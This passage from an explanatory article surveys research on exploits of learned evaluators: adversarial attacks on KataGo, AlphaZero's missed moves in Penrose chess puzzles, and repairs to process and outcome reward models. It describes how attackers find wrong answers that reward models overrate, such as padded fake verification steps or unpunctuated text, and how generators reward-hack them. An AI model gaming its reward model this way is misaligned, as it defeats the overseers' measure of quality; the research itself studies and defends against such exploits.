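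Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network was to blame. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails for large groups. They trained a Go program with a transformer instead, the type of network used in language models. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. They now suspect self-play, because an opponent that evaluates positions in the same way as the program is unlikely to expose its errors.

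KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary games, so finding out whether the new networks still misjudge rings would require training an attacker against them.

### Good moves that the search had missed

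Under-scoring is easier to repair if people already know which good candidates the search misses. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 chess positions that people can judge correctly but that mislead programs, including Penrose positions, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. In the original Penrose position, White can draw by moving the king to a neighbouring white square and loses with any other move. AlphaZero's value network predicted that White would win, but after a search the program predicted that White would lose.

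With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of this Penrose set. It also solved 11.76% of a Challenge set of 15 puzzles that need several correct moves in a row. Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions. They added further changes one at a time:

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
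| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Games also start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Games also start from intermediate positions | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random choice of moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Changes to the move counter used for declaring draws | 94.11% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from the starting positions, which gave AlphaZero game results from positions of a kind it would otherwise rarely have reached. The smaller gains on the Challenge set suggest that it could still miss a good move later in the solution unless training also forced it to explore there.

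These solve rates are for puzzles that AlphaZero had practised. When Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88.24% of the rest. When they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on the other, it solved 11.76%. As with KataGo's rings, the repair transferred to close variations but much less to a different example of the same idea.

In a separate experiment, Zahavy and colleagues tried to find missed moves without knowing the puzzles in advance. They trained a team of players that shared one network. They trained one player only to win and gave the others an extra reward for reaching different positions from their teammates. Every player searched each puzzle, and a rule chose one player's move based on the search results.

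With a team of five, this solved 2.94% more of the Penrose set than the player trained only to win, and 11.06% more of a set of 200 hard puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts. A team of ten with a much larger search budget gained 9.16% on the hard puzzles but did 0.61% worse on the Penrose set, which is within the margin of error. Diversity helped on some puzzles, but it helped far less on Penrose positions than training on them did. The players also found solutions that the selection rule failed to choose, so the more varied search still depended on a guide to make the final choice.

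In matches from 74 openings, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 57%. The player trained only to win accounted for about 30 of those points on its own. The rest came from choosing a player for each opening based on the results of other games from that opening.

### Repairing a process reward model

Shihab and Afrin applied the loop to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that they had found to overrate padded wrong solutions when it averaged the step scores. They divided 107 grade-school problems into two halves and searched the first half for exploits, which gave them 20. An exact check of the final answer confirmed that each edited solution was wrong. They then trained a small set of added parameters for 60 steps, with a penalty of

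max(0, score of the wrong solution − score of the original + 0.10).

If the original scores 0.70 and the wrong solution 0.83, the penalty is 0.23. The penalty reaches zero once the wrong solution scores at least 0.10 below the original. A second term kept the PRM's scores for ordinary solutions close to their old values. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by changing all the PRM's scores.

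Shihab and Afrin then ran a fresh search on the half they had set aside. They repeated the repair three times, with two searches each:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 8 of 54 (0.148) | 2 to 4 of 54 (0.037–0.074) |
| Largest rise in score from an exploit | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Chance of scoring a correct solution above a wrong one | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |
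| Error of the scores as probabilities (Brier score) | 0.342 | Up to 0.385 |

Exploits became rarer and the PRM ranked solutions better, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Accurate probabilities matter when a search compares scores with a fixed cut-off or multiplies them.

The way Shihab and Afrin chose exploits for training made little difference. Training on random edits, an exhaustive list or only the strongest attacks worked at least as well as training on their more elaborate mix of exploits. Extra training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. The test was narrow, though, because all 20 exploits used the same trick of adding steps that look like checks of the answer. A different kind of exploit might still have worked after the repair. Also, no one trained a generator against the repaired PRM.

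### Why repairing most cases can leave the worst one

Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of known exploits a repair has removed doesn't by itself limit how severe the worst remaining exploit can be. If a repair completely removes 99 of 100 kinds of exploit but leaves the most severe one, the worst case hasn't improved.

They illustrate this with an artificial map of 576 kinds of exploit, each with a known severity. A search explores the map, and every exploit it finds is then repaired almost perfectly:

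| Share of the map repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

The average is easier to control. If a repair covers a share ρ of the kinds and leaves each with a severity of at most ε, the average severity is at most

ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U,

where U is the greatest severity among the rest, including any harm that the repair itself has caused there. With ρ = 0.96, ε = 0.02 and U = 0.62, the average is at most 0.044. That would be reassuring for candidates picked at random, but a strong search looks for the highest scores, so it may well find the exploit with a severity of 0.62.

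Bounding the severity of the worst exploit requires knowing how far any possible exploit can be from a tested one. If tested exploits have severity at most ε, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every exploit lies within a distance r of a tested one, then the worst severity is at most ε + L · r. For edits to written solutions, there is no agreed measure of distance and no practical way to establish r. Shihab and Afrin put rough estimates from their experiments into the formula and got a bound of 0.48, which is higher than the severity of any exploit they had found. The bound fell only when they assumed that all 25 types of edit in their test had been checked, and it would still not cover other types.

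### Training an attacker against a reward model

For open-ended answers, no game result or exact check can provide the labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. They train a language model as an attacker, which earns

R₁ − λ · R₂

for an answer, where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the second one, and λ is usually above 1. The formula applies only if R₁ is higher than the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 2 and −1 earns 4, while one that scores 2 from both models earns −2. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that only the target model likes.

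It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the answers the models overrated had no punctuation, or had random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary answer in each pair as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. Generators could train against the repaired models for three times as many steps as usual without reward hacking.

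The labels depend on the assumption that a strong disagreement between the two models means a bad answer. When a third model judged quality, this was largely true of the attacker's answers, where disagreement and quality had a correlation of −0.70. Among ordinary answers, the correlation was only −0.05. The method can't find exploits that both reward models overrate. It could also mislabel an unusually good answer if the target model scored it highly and the second model didn't. Training on that label would make the target model score such answers too low.

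Another option is *joint training*, which updates the guide while the generator learns from it. The guide then keeps training on the current generator's outputs, including new exploits. *rePIRL* does this with alternating updates. Shihab and Afrin cite Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), who train a generator and a PRM together so that the generator produces increasingly difficult wrong steps for the PRM to learn from.

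Joint training fixes exploits sooner after they appear, but it still needs labels from outside the jointly trained pair. If the guide labels its own training examples, an answer it overrates goes back into training labeled as good. An exact check on even some of the problems can break this cycle.

### Whether repeated repair converges

Repeated repair would eventually remove every exploit if there were only a few kinds and each repair removed a whole kind. The Go results are evidence against the second condition. The ring attack looks like a single trick to a person, but KataGo had to learn its variations almost one by one, and attackers kept finding more. *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in image recognition, in which researchers propose a defence against one method of attack, others find a method that defeats it, and the process starts again.

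The reward-model results look more hopeful than those in Go, but researchers have tested the reward-model repairs less severely. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their own attack method no longer worked. The repaired Go networks also usually beat the attackers they had trained against, and researchers found that the networks were still vulnerable only by training attackers again, sometimes from a different starting point.

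There is better evidence that repair makes the next exploit take more computation to find. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original, and they think that much more training of this kind might make attacks require an impractical amount of computation. After nine rounds of repair, a new attacker could still beat KataGo easily when its searches were short, but hardly ever won when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

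A repair that makes exploits harder to find can be valuable even if some remain. In the earlier example of best-of-N sampling with rare exploits, removing nine-tenths of them raises peak expected quality from about 1.27 to about 1.8. But at 10,000 samples, expected quality still falls to about −2.2, almost as low as it was at 1,000 samples before the repair.
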